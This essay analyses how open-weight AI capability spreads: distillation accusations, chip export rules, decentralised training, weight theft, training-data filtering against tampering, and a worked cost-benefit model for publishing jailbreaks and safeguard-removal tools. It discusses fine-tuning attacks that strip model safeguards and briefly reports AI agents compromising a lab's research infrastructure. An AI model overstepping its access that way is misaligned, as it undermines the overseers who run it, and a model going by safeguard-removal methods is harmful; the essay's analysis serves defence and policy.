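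In July, the British government's testers at UK AISI found a somewhat shorter lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that recent open models trailed closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. The testers treat the network result as weaker evidence because they have few such simulations and none includes an active defender.

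Open models were also cheaper to run. A simulated attack of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. V4-Pro's cost is presumably so low because most of the tokens are cheap input that the agent rereads. V4-Pro also did worse on that attack than the other models.

A model can be close to the leaders on broad tests but far behind them in a dangerous skill. In the same month, the British testers and their American counterparts examined Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models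 averaged 76.2%. On Raschka's general measure, K3 was about three months behind.

An actor who downloads the weights still has to run them. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page. At one byte each, they fill the memory of 35 H100s, so an actor would need to rent five eight-chip machines, at about $120 an hour in total. A person with $10,000 could run the model for three and a half days, and a group with $1 million could run it for almost a year.

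### Why a model's answers are worth copying

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. This saves the student's developer a long search for correct solutions. Suppose the student solves a certain hard problem once in a thousand attempts, at 2,000 tokens per attempt. Its developer has to generate about two million tokens, and check every attempt, to get one correct solution to train on. A teacher that succeeds half the time needs only about 4,000 tokens, and its owner has already paid for the training that made it so reliable. Teachers can also write practice tasks and grade the student's attempts, which otherwise takes a lot of labour.

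AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that training on US models' answers attracts developers short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. A team can keep a good answer and train on it as often as it likes.

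A narrow skill costs little to copy. In one project that Reuters found, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to fine-tune Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B. If the examples averaged 1,000 tokens, one pass over them would take about 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP, or about three hours on one H100, and cost about $9. The researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

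Copying a model's full range of abilities takes far more. Sixteen million exchanges of 2,000 tokens each, or 32 billion tokens in total, would cost about $1.1 million at ten times V4-Pro's listed price. Training a model of V4-Pro's size on them once would take only about a thousandth of the operations in V4-Pro's main training run. But the developer must already have a model of that size, and using the teacher's tasks for reinforcement learning would take more compute because the student has to attempt each task many times. Reuters concludes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

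Distillation therefore offers a lone wrongdoer little that open weights don't already provide. It matters most to organisations that can train large models and want to catch up, and some of those work for states. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) covers an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Reuters found that military researchers had trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

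### Anthropic's accusations and the replies

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the traffic involved programming, using tools and carrying out long tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

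*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the American think tank SCSP, adds to the earlier accusations more than 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba. It puts the total at 44.8 million or more exchanges, through roughly 49,000 accounts.

These counts come from Anthropic's own records, and SCSP describes them as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported restrictions on chip exports to China. It is even less clear how much the exchanges helped. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure the gain from any one campaign.

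Alibaba and Shanghai Jiao Tong University did not respond to Reuters, and the Chinese government has made most of the public replies. In September 2026 the American agencies NSA, FBI and CISA issued an advisory on distillation that accused six Chinese firms. China's foreign ministry dismissed it as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The same ministry said that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

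Distillation is legal, and laboratories routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about permission, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models. Just Security also raises the charge of hypocrisy, because American laboratories trained their own models on text scraped from the internet, often in ways that may have been violations too.

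The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. SCSP, though critical of the Chinese companies, accepts that benchmark scores cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

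Companies that sell access to a model can't easily block distillation, because a distiller's questions can look much like an ordinary customer's. In written testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) said that these companies face a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping their products easy to use, and that their efforts against misuse have had mixed success so far.

### Rented chips and the American export rules

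An actor who rents chips still pays for every hour of the run, but renting gives a company access to chips that it could not buy or import.

Chinese companies have reportedly trained AI models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Reuters' *China's tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips* (2025) cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asia, though Reuters could not verify it. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German news report, cites The Information's account that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to the development of Kimi K3.

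A US Commerce Department rule introduced in November 2026 limits this kind of access. Anyone supplying American chips to a data centre outside the United States needs an export licence if the centre gives companies from China and other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s.

At nanochat's speed, 750 H100s perform about 10^25 FLOP in a year, roughly as much as V4-Pro's main run used. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take them more than nine years. The threshold therefore constrains few actors other than laboratories that want to train a frontier model within a few months. A group with $1 million could rent 750 H100s for about 18 days, and a company with $10 million could rent them for about six months, so a criminal group would run out of money long before it needed a licence.

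The rule may have made chips slightly cheaper to rent for other customers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) appeared next to news that Asian data centres were looking for American clients to replace Chinese demand. The rent for a B300, one of Nvidia's newer chips, had fallen 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, though the fall could have other causes.

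### Pooling scattered hardware

*Decentralised training* spreads one run over machines in different places that communicate over the internet. The difficulty is the volume of data they must exchange. In ordinary training, the chips combine their updates to the weights after every step, and inside a data centre this takes seconds. For a 72-billion-parameter model, one full update at two bytes per parameter is 144 gigabytes and would take 19 minutes to send over a one-gigabit connection. So each participant trains its own copy of the model for a while, then sends the others a heavily compressed summary of what changed.

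In November 2024 the American company Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that it trained on a trillion tokens with machines on three continents. By the usual formula that took 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The largest run with published figures as of March 2026 was Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

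That is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1, but only about a twentieth of V4-Pro's main run and a two-hundredth of a 10^26 FLOP run. If pooled runs kept growing eightfold every 16 months, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in a little over three years. I wouldn't put much weight on a trend based on two points, and frontier runs may be larger by then.

Pooling compute also doesn't reduce the total cost. At nanochat's speed and price, Covenant-72B's training operations would cost about $900,000, which the participants have to share. Owners of gaming cards could not easily have joined. If training takes as much memory per parameter as the full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B, each copy of a 72-billion-parameter model needs about 580 gigabytes, which takes a machine with eight H100s. Participants could split a copy, but they would then have to exchange data at every step.

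A criminal group would also have trouble keeping decentralised training secret. Partners who help train a model can usually see what they are training it on, and the group would need very many partners to get near the frontier. A state or large company that owns chips in several cities does not have this problem. It can use decentralised training to combine sites that are each too small for the run, which could weaken a rule that counts the chips in one data centre at a time.

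### Stealing weights

A closed model the size of K3.1 Pro would be a file of about 2.8 terabytes, which takes around six hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. Someone who stole it would avoid the entire cost of training and could remove the developer's safeguards as cheaply as from any open-weight model.

Getting hold of the model's weights is the hard part. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND study that Nevo and colleagues published in 2024, lists 38 kinds of attack, some within an amateur's reach and others that only a leading state could carry out. Sometimes no break-in is necessary. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. Meta's restrictions no longer controlled access, and LLaMA was in effect an open-weight model.

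Someone who steals a model's weights and keeps them private mostly gains time. On current figures, an open-weight model will match a stolen general-purpose model in about three months and a stolen hacking model in six or seven. Half a year's lead in hacking could be very valuable to an intelligence service, but a small group would have to pay for the theft and then for about 35 H100s. A state with its own laboratory gains a more lasting benefit, because it can use the stolen model to train its own models, with no limit on queries and no company able to cut off access.

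### Delays at Chinese laboratories

One reading of this evidence is that actors can get around compute barriers. Chinese companies still publish the best open-weight models despite American chip controls. According to SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's index, the gap between the American and Chinese frontiers shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025. Just Security describes a long series of restrictions, each of which led to a workaround.

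Alternatively, compute may still limit even people who know the methods. Chinese laboratories invent many of their own techniques, yet DeepSeek was still short of chips. SCSP estimated that the gap had widened again to about 9 points by November 2025. According to a US Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security, the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China had 14%.

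The newest evidence comes from a second Reuters investigation in November 2026, which The Business Times carried. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, that month but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Now that OpenAI and Anthropic are shutting it out, Moonshot has reportedly begun to distil Google's and Meta's models (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

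This is weaker evidence about chips than it appears. Z.ai was already running late when the rule took effect on November 19, so the rule can hardly explain that delay. The delays that people blame on chips are forecasts from anonymous insiders. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 in November, building it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times larger.

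Even so, I think the delays support the second reading. These laboratories used distillation and overseas rental as substitutes for compute they lacked at home, and their schedules slipped when the United States and its companies restricted those substitutes. Anthropic similarly argues that distilling at scale itself requires advanced chips. A delay of some months matters to a laboratory, but it falls far short of excluding it.

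A delay at Moonshot also delays everyone who was waiting to download its next model. Closed models reached K3.1 Pro's level at the start of September 2026. KIberblick reports that Kimi K4 might not arrive until the middle of 2027, and if nobody else published a better open model before then, the lag behind closed models would grow from three months to about ten. Amazon or another American company could well publish one sooner, since Ergo was about six months behind at its release. If American open models stayed about six months behind, losing the Chinese ones would lengthen the wait by about three months.

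## When is data the barrier instead of compute?

Someone who copies a model gets everything it learned in training, but has to supply material on any subject the training text never covered. That material can cost far more than the computing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 6.9-billion-parameter model on specialised biology papers for 17 hours, using two Nvidia H200s (a newer chip than the H100). That is about $100 of computing at nanochat's rental price. The papers came from a set of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make.

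### Why data can be out of reach

Some data is private, such as an online retailer's years of purchase records or a government's files on its citizens. A published method for predicting behaviour is of little use without similar data. Pilz and colleagues note that if one actor holds most of the good data in a field, cheaper compute does less to help its competitors catch up.

Other data is expensive because somebody has to write down the right answers. If a doctor takes ten minutes per case and charges $100 an hour, 10,000 labelled cases cost about $167,000. If each case is 1,000 tokens long, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on all of them once costs about 90 cents.

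Data can also be physically hard to produce. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) gives the example of robots, which take time to run, break things and need somebody to reset the task after each attempt. Chemical and medical tests are costly for similar reasons. Data for ancient languages is limited to the texts that survive.

Finally, the owner may withhold the data. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but not the text they had removed from the training data, because it covered subjects that could help someone build a biological weapon.

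Data is a weaker barrier for general-purpose language models, which can learn from ordinary text. Pilz and colleagues did not think a lack of data limited such models at the time, though they cited a forecast that high-quality text might run out by 2026.

### What happens when models need less data

Pilz and colleagues took their access and performance effects from Tucker and colleagues, who first described them for data. Let *f(d)* be the performance that a system reaches with *d* examples. If more data always helps, an improvement in *data efficiency* makes *d* examples worth some larger number, *g(d)*:

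**new performance = f(g(d)), where g(d) > d.**

When data is the barrier, the access effect means that reaching a given performance takes fewer examples, and the performance effect means that the same dataset produces a better system.

Who gains more depends on the form of *g*. Some improvements work like adding a fixed number of examples, *g(d) = d + c*. Tucker and colleagues suggest this form for *transfer learning*, in which a system that has learned from one dataset starts with an advantage on another task. Other improvements work like multiplying the data, *g(d) = a × d*, as when better sensors make every example more informative. The table compares the effect of each form on two actors, using made-up numbers.

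| Actor | Examples it has | Worth after adding 100,000 | Worth after multiplying by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 1,000 | 101,000 | 10,000 |
| Large company | 1,000,000 | 1,100,000 | 10,000,000 |

The first improvement shrinks the company's lead from 1,000 times as much data to about 11 times. The second leaves the ratio unchanged. Using a published pretrained model is a form of transfer learning, so it should help most the people with the least data of their own.

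Tucker and colleagues describe fake video as a harm that spread because AI methods came to need less data. A method that needed thousands of hours of footage of the victim would threaten few people, but a 2019 system needed as few as 32 frames. Tucker and colleagues add that defenders also gain from needing less data, so the net effect on misuse varies by field.

They also doubt that data efficiency makes competition between companies more equal. A 5% rise in customer engagement earns more for a company with more customers. Small improvements can matter even when a system is already nearly perfect. A system that gets each task right with probability *p* completes on average *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) tasks before its first error, which is 99 tasks at 99% accuracy and 999 at 99.9%. A government that checks a million faces a day would make 10,000 mistakes a day at 99% accuracy and 1,000 at 99.9%. Only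 those with enough data to reach the higher accuracy get this benefit.

Removing a model's safeguards is the extreme case of needing little data, because the model already has the knowledge. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) cites one method that needs a single prompt. For data to be a real barrier, a developer has to keep the model from acquiring the knowledge or make the model slow to learn it later.

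### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues set out the second of these aims in *Self-Destructing Models* (2022). They argued that restrictions on chip exports can limit who trains large models but do little once the weights are public. They wanted public models to be so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would rather start from scratch.

They measured this cost separately for data and compute. The data version compares two models that learn the harmful task from the same *n* examples:

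**data advantage = best score of the pretrained model − best score of a model with random weights.**

The compute version fixes the score and compares how much compute each model needs to reach it. A perfectly blocked model has an advantage of zero or less on the harmful task in both versions, but stays useful for everything else. The two versions apply in different situations. If examples are easy to get, even a model with random weights will eventually learn the task, so a defender can at most remove the head start in compute.

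Henderson and colleagues experimented with a very small language model and a collection of professional biographies. The permitted task was to identify a person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify their gender, which stood in for a government picking out members of a minority. At first, a model with random weights could learn the blocked task to over 90% accuracy from 10 examples, so the researchers replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their" to make the task harder.

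Their training method repeatedly simulated an attacker by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the blocked task for a few steps and measuring how well the copy did. It then adjusted the original weights so that a copy fine-tuned this way would do worse, while keeping the model good at recognising professions. After 50,000 rounds, the team gave a separate attacker 50 tries at finding good fine-tuning settings, and repeated the attack six times. The blocked model did about as badly as one with random weights. An older method that skipped the simulated attacks had no visible effect.

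The experiment tested only the data requirement and left compute for later work. The defender also has to know the harmful task in advance and collect examples of it. TAR also simulates attacks, and it gave little protection in Hossain and colleagues' tests on much larger models.

### Leaving dangerous text out of training

O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop the model from learning the material at all by filtering its training data in two stages. The first stage searched every document for terms from a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 biology papers. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on expert-labelled documents selected which of the rest to remove. Filtering took under 1% of the operations used to train the model, though it occupied 80 H100s for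 a day and a half, or about $8,600 of rented time.

The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. At nanochat's speed and price, the computing would cost about $43,000 per model. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged. That was over 8% of the documents, many of them presumably harmless. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge.

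To measure the missing knowledge, the team used multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the standard test, so the team removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version that scored each answer separately instead of showing all four options together.

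Then they attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack throughout, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards that developers add after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid those safeguards but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

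O'Brien and colleagues don't consider this a large amount of fine-tuning in absolute terms, since extra steps cost so little. They think good data may become the attacker's bottleneck instead. Their attack used papers that other researchers had already collected as a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material, which could be much harder to assemble. They estimate that a good dataset might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time.

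This argument is plausible, but only the first person has to pay for a dataset, and the same is true of weights. The collection that O'Brien and colleagues used is free to researchers who register for it. The barrier lasts only until someone with a good collection publishes or leaks it. The $200,000 also paid for test questions and material on other subjects, so it is probably more than a single collection of papers would cost.

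An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each one. The filtered models did well because the abstracts contained the answers. The researchers point out that a person who can find such a document could also read it without the model. Filtering should therefore protect most when the information is hard to find and least when the attacker already has the document.

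Filtering training data also works only for some kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts, which come from a small share of the training text, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. Casper and colleagues similarly find that, on the evidence so far, filtering out a whole field of science can give lasting protection, but filtering out a narrow topic does not. They cite tests in which OpenAI's filtering for its gpt-oss models was ineffective, and they consider it an open question whether filtering can separate attack from defence in computer security, where both rely on much the same knowledge.

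Russinovich's defence also relies on the attacker's shortage of data. He trained eight models to give convincing but wrong answers if someone removes their refusals. For seven of them, an automated judge found a fatal error in 51% to 90% of the answers to dangerous requests, so an attacker has to be able to tell which answers are right. Someone with an independent source of correct information can get round the defence, and Russinovich excludes such people from his claims.

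### The dispute over filtering

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenge the Deep Ignorance result. They argue that how fast a model learns from fine-tuning depends on both the information it contains and how its weights represent what it computes.

A model that multiplies its input by the product of two weights, *a* × *b*, returns the input unchanged both when *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 and when *a* = 4 and *b* = ¼. Fine-tuning adjusts each weight in proportion to the other, so a small step changes the product in proportion to *a*² + *b*². That sum is 2 for the first pair of weights and about 16 for the second, so the second model learns about eight times as fast with the same step size. Many weights in large language models can be rescaled in this way. Rescaling them (a change of *parameterisation*)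 doesn't change the model's answers, and it takes a single pass over some of the weights, with no training or data.

Rosati and colleagues applied this to the published filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They fine-tuned each one for 293 updates on the weapons-related biology material and repeated every run three times.

| Model | Updates until it first got 60% of its training examples right | Final score on training examples | Final score on new examples |
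|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling let the filtered model learn its training examples as fast as the unfiltered one. It also made the unfiltered model, which had seen all the dangerous text, look more resistant than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance in the original paper was an artefact of parameterisation, and that filtering may have little or no effect once this is taken into account.

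The table supports a narrower conclusion, that a difference in learning speed over a short attack is poor evidence for filtering. On new examples, which better show whether the model has learned the subject, the rescaled filtered model still finished six points behind the unfiltered one. With three runs per model and a spread of several points between runs, that gap could be real or due to chance. The test was also much shorter than the original, with 293 updates against 10,000 steps, so it doesn't show what rescaling would do over 300 million tokens.

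The slowed-down unfiltered model is little use as a defence, because an attacker could undo the rescaling. The sped-up filtered model matters more to a developer deciding whether to rely on filtering.

The theoretical half of the paper is harder to dispute. Suppose a model has to learn to repeat its input, which is always 1 or −1. It multiplies the input by a single weight, *a*, which starts at zero, so its answers contain no information about the task. One step of fine-tuning can set *a* to 1 and make every answer correct. A model's ignorance of a harmful subject therefore can't guarantee that it will learn the subject slowly, because harmless training may have prepared it well. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can still help in practice.

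Neither paper addresses the argument about the price of data. The attackers in both started with a ready-made dataset, and rescaling a model doesn't help an attacker who lacks one.

### Training against a subject

In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi added a second defence to filtering. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to about a billion parameters from scratch. First they removed the most medical documents, up to 20% of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed documents, so that the model got worse at predicting medical text.

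They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed and counted how many training tokens it took to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model does.

| Parameters | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after DETER | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 | 3 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 4 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1.58 million | 14 |
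| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2.09 million | 20 |

DETER's advantage over filtering grew with model size, which is encouraging for the defender. Its side effects were also small. The largest model predicted general text almost as well as an unfiltered one, though it was noticeably worse at biology, which overlaps with medicine.

Fine-tuning a billion-parameter model on 2.09 million tokens still costs an attacker only about two cents. It takes about 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP, or half a minute on one H100. Glarou and Jaggi call these budgets small. Every model they tested caught up with the unfiltered one during their attacks.

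At all four model sizes, undoing DETER took between 0.010% and 0.017% as many tokens as pretraining. If 0.01% held for V4-Pro, which was trained on 33 trillion tokens, an attacker would need about 3.3 billion tokens of specialised text, over twenty times as much as in the collection O'Brien and colleagues used. Fine-tuning V4-Pro's active parameters on that much text would cost about $1,800 in compute, so the text would be harder to obtain than the compute. This estimate extrapolates very far from a model with a billion parameters, and an attacker might need less text if they reused it.

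Filtering alone also looks far weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where it held up against 300 million tokens, but the two papers used different tests. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicts medical papers, which it can get better at partly by picking up their style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could answer specific questions. On medical questions, DETER's advantage over filtering lasted to the end of the longest attack, but by then simply removing medical words and phrases from the training text worked about as well as DETER.

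Rosati and colleagues' objection may apply to DETER too. Glarou and Jaggi chose the best learning rate and schedule for the attacker, but they did not test every way of modifying a model and used only one training run per model.

### Genome models

Data is most likely to matter more than compute in biology, because some of the field's most useful models, such as AlphaFold, take little compute to train. A wrongdoer with enough compute to train such a model might still lack the right data.

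Evo 2, an open-weight model, learns from DNA sequences much as a language model learns from text. Its developers excluded from its training data the viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants. The original tests suggested that this worked, because Evo 2 was poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses.

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on already public data would restore the ability.

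| Ability | Compute used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the sequences of a virus species, after training on its close relatives | 0.72 H100-hours, about $2 | As good as on the harmless sequences from Evo 2's original training |
| Predicting the sequences of a more distant group of viruses | Up to 2,000 fine-tuning steps | Some improvement in one test and none to speak of in the other |
| Predicting the effects of mutations | 28.9 H100-hours, about $87 | Correlation with laboratory results rose from 0.03 to 0.16, close to that of a model trained without filtering |

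The first two results show that the attacker's data needs depend on what the developer removed. Removing one species does little if data on its relatives is available, because the model generalises from that data. Removing a whole group is a stronger barrier, because the attacker then needs data from that group.

Wei and colleagues got a correlation of 0.159, almost the same as in the third result, without any fine-tuning, by fitting a simple formula to the numbers inside the original model. Evo 2 seems to have learned something about mutations in human viruses from the data that remained, although its ordinary output did not show it. A correlation of 0.16 is weak, however, even for the unfiltered model. Wei and colleagues tested only one filtered model, and they say their results don't show a real-world threat.

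Most of the data left out of Evo 2's training could be downloaded. The public repository that Wei and colleagues used contained more than 10 million different virus sequences from human hosts. Leaving these sequences out of one model restricts people who can only use the model as released, but does little to stop someone who can fine-tune it.

A stronger barrier would have to cover the data as well as the model, and it would work best for scarce data. Laboratory measurements are much scarcer than sequences. The mutation tests drew on 16 datasets with about 156,000 measurements. Wei and colleagues found only 369 usable records for another test, which compared the model's predictions with how lethal different virus strains were in mice. Restricting access to future laboratory measurements would affect fewer researchers than closing the sequence repositories, but it couldn't withdraw what laboratories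 have already published.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company with a closed model could also vary access by user. It could filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data and keep it in a separate database that the model could use only when working for trusted users. A vaccine researcher would then get full answers, while the model would lack the knowledge to give them to a stranger. This works only while the company controls the model, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to their own database.

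If the data gets out, governments can still control physical materials. Pilz and colleagues mention limits on laboratory equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone with both the model and the knowledge from making a pathogen.

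## Does a publication empower states and large laboratories, or individuals?

The actors who gain most from a publication are those in the Goldilocks zone, who can use a method but could not have found it. To compare two publications, we also need to know how many such actors there are, how much harm each could do, and what defenders learn. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss these factors without putting numbers on them. A simple way to combine them is

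**change in expected harm = sum over groups of [number of actors × (probability of misuse with publication − probability without it) × harm per misuse] − gain to defenders.**

If the total is positive, publishing adds harm. A group that lacks the resources to use the method contributes almost nothing to the total, because both probabilities are close to zero. The same is true of a group that would have found the method anyway, because its two probabilities are nearly equal.

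### Three invented examples

Every number in the next two tables is invented. The "actors" are people or organisations that would consider misusing the method, the probabilities cover one year, and the gain to defenders is the harm they prevent because they read the publication.

| Publication | Group | Actors | Misuse if published | Misuse if not | Harm per misuse | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
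| Jailbreak prompt | Individuals | 100,000 | 2% | 1.5% | $1,000 | $0.5 million |
| Jailbreak prompt | Small organised groups | 1,000 | 20% | 18% | $50,000 | $1 million |
| Safeguard-removal tool | Individuals | 100,000 | 3% | 2% | $1,000 | $1 million |
| Safeguard-removal tool | Small organised groups | 1,000 | 25% | 20% | $50,000 | $2.5 million |
| Frontier training recipe | States and large laboratories | 10 | 12% | 10% | $1 billion | $200 million |

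A publication adds no misuse risk from groups that don't need it or can't use it. States have their own tools and don't need a published jailbreak, and individuals can't afford a frontier training run.

| Publication | Added harm | Gain to defenders | Change in expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompt | $1.5 million | $3 million | −$1.5 million |
| Safeguard-removal tool | $3.5 million | $0.5 million | +$3 million |
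| Frontier training recipe | $200 million | $20 million | +$180 million |

On these numbers, publishing the jailbreak reduces harm. The company that runs the model reads the prompt and patches the weakness, which prevents a quarter of the $12 million in harm that the prompt would otherwise do in a year. If the patch prevented less than an eighth, publishing would add harm. Publishing would also add harm if the jailbreak were new and hard to find. If only 0.1% of the individuals and 2% of the groups would have used it without publication, publishing would add $10.9 million in harm, far more than the patch prevents.

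The safeguard-removal tool does more harm than good because nobody can patch a model that people have already downloaded, so defenders gain only a lesson for the next model. This answer depends on what the tool's users would have done without it. If they could have downloaded an altered copy of the model instead, the tool might raise misuse by only a tenth as much, and the added harm would be $350,000, less than the gain to defenders. The tool breaks even if it raises misuse by a seventh as much. For popular models the true fraction may well be lower, since a good altered version of the largest Llama 3 was public within 20 days.

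The result for the training recipe depends entirely on ten actors and a guess about how much damage they could do. If each misuse caused $100 million of harm instead of $1 billion, the added harm would equal the gain to defenders. The two would also be equal if publishing raised the probability of misuse by 0.2 percentage points instead of 2, which could happen if the ten actors would soon have worked out the recipe themselves.

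The recipe looks about 60 times as harmful as the tool, but that ranking could easily change too. If an unlocked model could help a small group do $10 million of damage instead of $50,000, small groups alone would add $500 million in harm. The harm figure is also an average, so rare disasters can raise it. One $50 million disaster in every thousand misuses would add $50,000 and double it. We can use a method's price to decide which rows of the table to fill in, but the size of the harm depends mostly on what the model can do.

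### Costly recipes and the actors who can be watched

The case for publishing recipes that require a lot of compute starts with how few actors could use them. A frontier training run takes tens of thousands of chips, and governments can see who buys them and where they go, whereas nobody can monitor 100,000 individuals with laptops. Pilz and colleagues argue that overseeing the largest investors in compute can address the most severe risks, at least for a time, if those risks come from the most capable models. They don't conclude that laboratories should publish their recipes. Some proposals for international agreements go further and would let algorithms circulate freely while monitoring large computing clusters.

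There is some evidence that outsiders can watch a large developer closely. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. The team reviewed internal performance data, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to go further by embedding evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

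Large developers can also pause their work when they find a problem. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company discovered in July 2026 that its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a training service and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. If monitoring of this kind kept the ten actors' probability of misuse at 10.1%, the recipe in the example would add only $10 million of harm, and publishing it would be worthwhile.

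But the outside evaluators saw less than this suggests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic had invited them in, which a government running a secret military project would not do. For some of the worst misuses, the government responsible for oversight would itself be the wrongdoer.

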